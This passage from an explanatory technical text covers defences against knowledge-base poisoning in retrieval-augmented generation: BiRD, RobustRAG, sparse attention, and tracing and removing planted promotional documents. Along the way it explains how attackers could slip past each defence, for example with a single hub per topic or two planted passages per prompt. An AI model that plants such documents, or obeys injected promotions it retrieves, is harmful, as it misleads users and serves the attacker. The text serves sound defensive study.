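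$$S(d) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(q, d)}{1 - \rho}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(q, d)$ is the similarity between the question and the document, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists, calculated over the documents they share. It is 1 if the shared documents are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed, and the method sets it to 0 if the lists share fewer than two documents. BiRD removes any document that scores above 2.5. A document with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.0 and is kept if $\rho$ is 0.2, but scores 4.0 and is removed if $\rho$ is 0.8.

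Gao and colleagues tested the BiRD defence with three data sets, three retrievers and three language models, planting five documents per question. On average across the 27 combinations, the PoisonedRAG attack produced its false answer for 87% of questions without a defence and 23% with BiRD. For prompt injection, which is closer to an instruction to promote a brand, the rate was 28% without a defence and 29% with BiRD. Both attacks counted as successful when the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer, so the study doesn't show how BiRD affects a promotion that appears alongside a correct answer.

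BiRD also removed useful documents. When there was no attack, the average share of correct answers fell from 79% to 68%. Gao and colleagues report that BiRD added an average of 0.9 seconds per question.

BiRD would probably miss a hub, judging by the hub's geometry. In the worked example from the experiments on retrieval, a hub has a similarity of 0.6 with every question and every ordinary document. If BiRD used the hub as a query, all the ordinary documents would tie, and the hub's list would be an arbitrary selection from the knowledge base. In a collection of 100,000 documents, that list would rarely share two documents with the question's list. The correlation would then be 0 and the hub's score 0.6, far below the threshold.

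A real hub would be closer to some documents than to others, and several hubs planted together might make each other easier to detect. But a promoter can avoid this by planting only one for each topic. Gao and colleagues tested neither hubs nor an attacker who knew about the defence. They also set the threshold using documents from PoisonedRAG, each written to match a single question.

### Answering from each document separately

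When a generator reads all its documents in one prompt, a single one can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limit this influence by isolating the documents and then combining the results. Their system, RobustRAG, has two versions. The version based on keywords has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each of ten passages alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
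2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It discards the keywords with too few votes.
4. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

Such a vote can remove promotions as well as false answers, even though a coupon code contradicts nothing in the other passages, because RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if enough answers contain it. If all ten passages produce an answer to a question about salt and only the planted one produces the code, the code appears in one answer. The settings for short answers require two, so the software discards it.

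The number of votes needed depends on how many passages helped. A keyword survives if its count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that gave an answer. Xiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$ for short answers, and $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ for long ones. The table shows the resulting number of votes.

| Passages that gave an answer | Votes needed, short answers | Votes needed, long answers |
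|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a patient asks about parking, which only one leaflet covers, and the retriever also returns a hub that carries a promotion with a coupon code. If the model replies "I don't know" to the other eight passages, only two answers remain and a single vote is enough, so the coupon code reaches the last step. Hubs also rank best on questions like this, which few documents cover.

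The promotion could still fail. If the planted passage is a soft ad unrelated to parking, the model may reply "I don't know" to it as well, which the software ignores. An instruction to include the code is more likely to produce a reply that the software keeps. At the last step, the model sees the code in a list of keywords and may leave it out of the answer. An attacker who gets two planted passages into the same prompt has enough votes for short answers, even when all ten passages help.

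The second version works while the model is writing. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. If nine passages lead the model to end the answer and a planted one leads it to continue with an advertisement, the answer ends. For long answers, the leading token must beat the runner-up by at least 1, or the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents. One passage can contribute at most 1, so a planted passage can't force a token into the answer without support from others. A true detail found in only one passage may be lost for the same reason.

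Xiang and colleagues tested both versions of RobustRAG with one planted passage among ten, on 100 questions from each of two short-answer data sets and 50 requests for biographies. Without a defence, prompt injection and PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's chosen response in 37% to 100% of cases. With RobustRAG, the rate was at most 15%, and 0% for biographies.

RobustRAG also has a calculated guarantee that covers attackers who know the defence and can write anything in one passage. For 26% to 38% of the short-answer questions, its response will contain the correct answer whatever the passage contains. This is useful against attacks that aim to cause wrong answers, but it doesn't rule out promotion, because the scoring only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the response. A correct answer followed by a coupon code would pass.

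RobustRAG usually reduced accuracy only slightly on short-answer questions, and with one model accuracy rose from 69% to 71%. It reduced the quality of biographies more. With Mistral-7B, their quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version and settings. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

Gao and colleagues got much worse results when they tested RobustRAG against five planted documents per question. PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 50% of questions on average, and prompt injection for 54%, nearly twice its rate without a defence. One possible reason is that the model follows an injected instruction more readily when it reads the passage alone, and the answers from five such passages can then outnumber the rest.

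Their test of the method may not have been fair, though. Even without an attack, only 36% of answers were correct on average, and only 16% to 21% with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. Xiang and colleagues reported 61% to 62% for a version of the same model on the same data set, using passages from Google Search. With a difference this large, the two groups probably configured the system differently.

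### Restricting attention between documents

Dekel and colleagues proposed a related approach in 2026, sparse attention between documents. In an ordinary prompt, earlier documents can influence how the model represents later ones. Sparse attention blocks this influence, so a poisoned document can't change how the model represents the other documents. The method doesn't require a separate answer for each document.

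For promotion, sparse attention differs from RobustRAG mainly in that it doesn't count votes. The model can still draw on every document while writing the answer, including the one with the coupon code. Sparse attention could help against a false answer, which has to compete with the correct documents, by weakening its influence on them. But a coupon code can appear in the answer without influencing any other document, so success against false answers would be weak evidence that sparse attention stops promotion.

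### Tracing the document

If a promotion gets past these defences, the operator has to find the document behind it. The easiest way is to log which documents go into each prompt and compare the affected answers with the others. In the earlier invented example, with 30% coverage and a 40% inclusion rate, the planted document was in the prompt for all 1,200 affected answers, but for only 1,800 of the other 8,800, or about 20%. A general information page unrelated to the promotion would appear in a similar share of prompts in both groups, unless it tended to be retrieved for the same questions as the planted document.

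The operator can test the suspicion by removing the document from the prompt and asking the same question again. One clean answer proves little, because at an inclusion rate of 40%, 60% of answers would lack the promotion even with the document present. The chance of ten clean answers in a row with the document present would be only 0.6%.

If two documents in the same prompt contain the promotion, removing one may not change the answer. The operator can instead give the model one document at a time, as RobustRAG does, and check which ones produce the promotion. For a prompt with five documents and ten attempts per document, the model must generate 50 answers.

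### Removal and retesting

The operator then has to delete every copy of the planted document, including its chunks and vectors in the index, along with any saved answers and any notes in assistant memory that repeat the promotion. The operator also has to block the source, or the next crawl may bring the document back. Searching for the company name, link or code can find other planted documents that the affected answers didn't reveal.

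Deleting the planted document also doesn't repair a retriever that the attacker has tampered with, as in the experiment by Clop and Teglia. The attacker could plant another document with a similar vector, and the retriever would probably return it for the same questions. The operator would have to go back to an earlier version of the retriever or train a new one on clean data.

After the clean-up, the operator should repeat the questions that used to bring up the promotion. If the promotion still appeared in 1% of answers, a test of 100 questions would miss it 37% of the time, and a test of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 questions, and even that rate would affect ten answers a day in a system that handles 10,000 queries daily. The operator also needs to repeat the retrieval count on a fresh set of queries, because an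 attacker who loses one document can plant another on a different topic.
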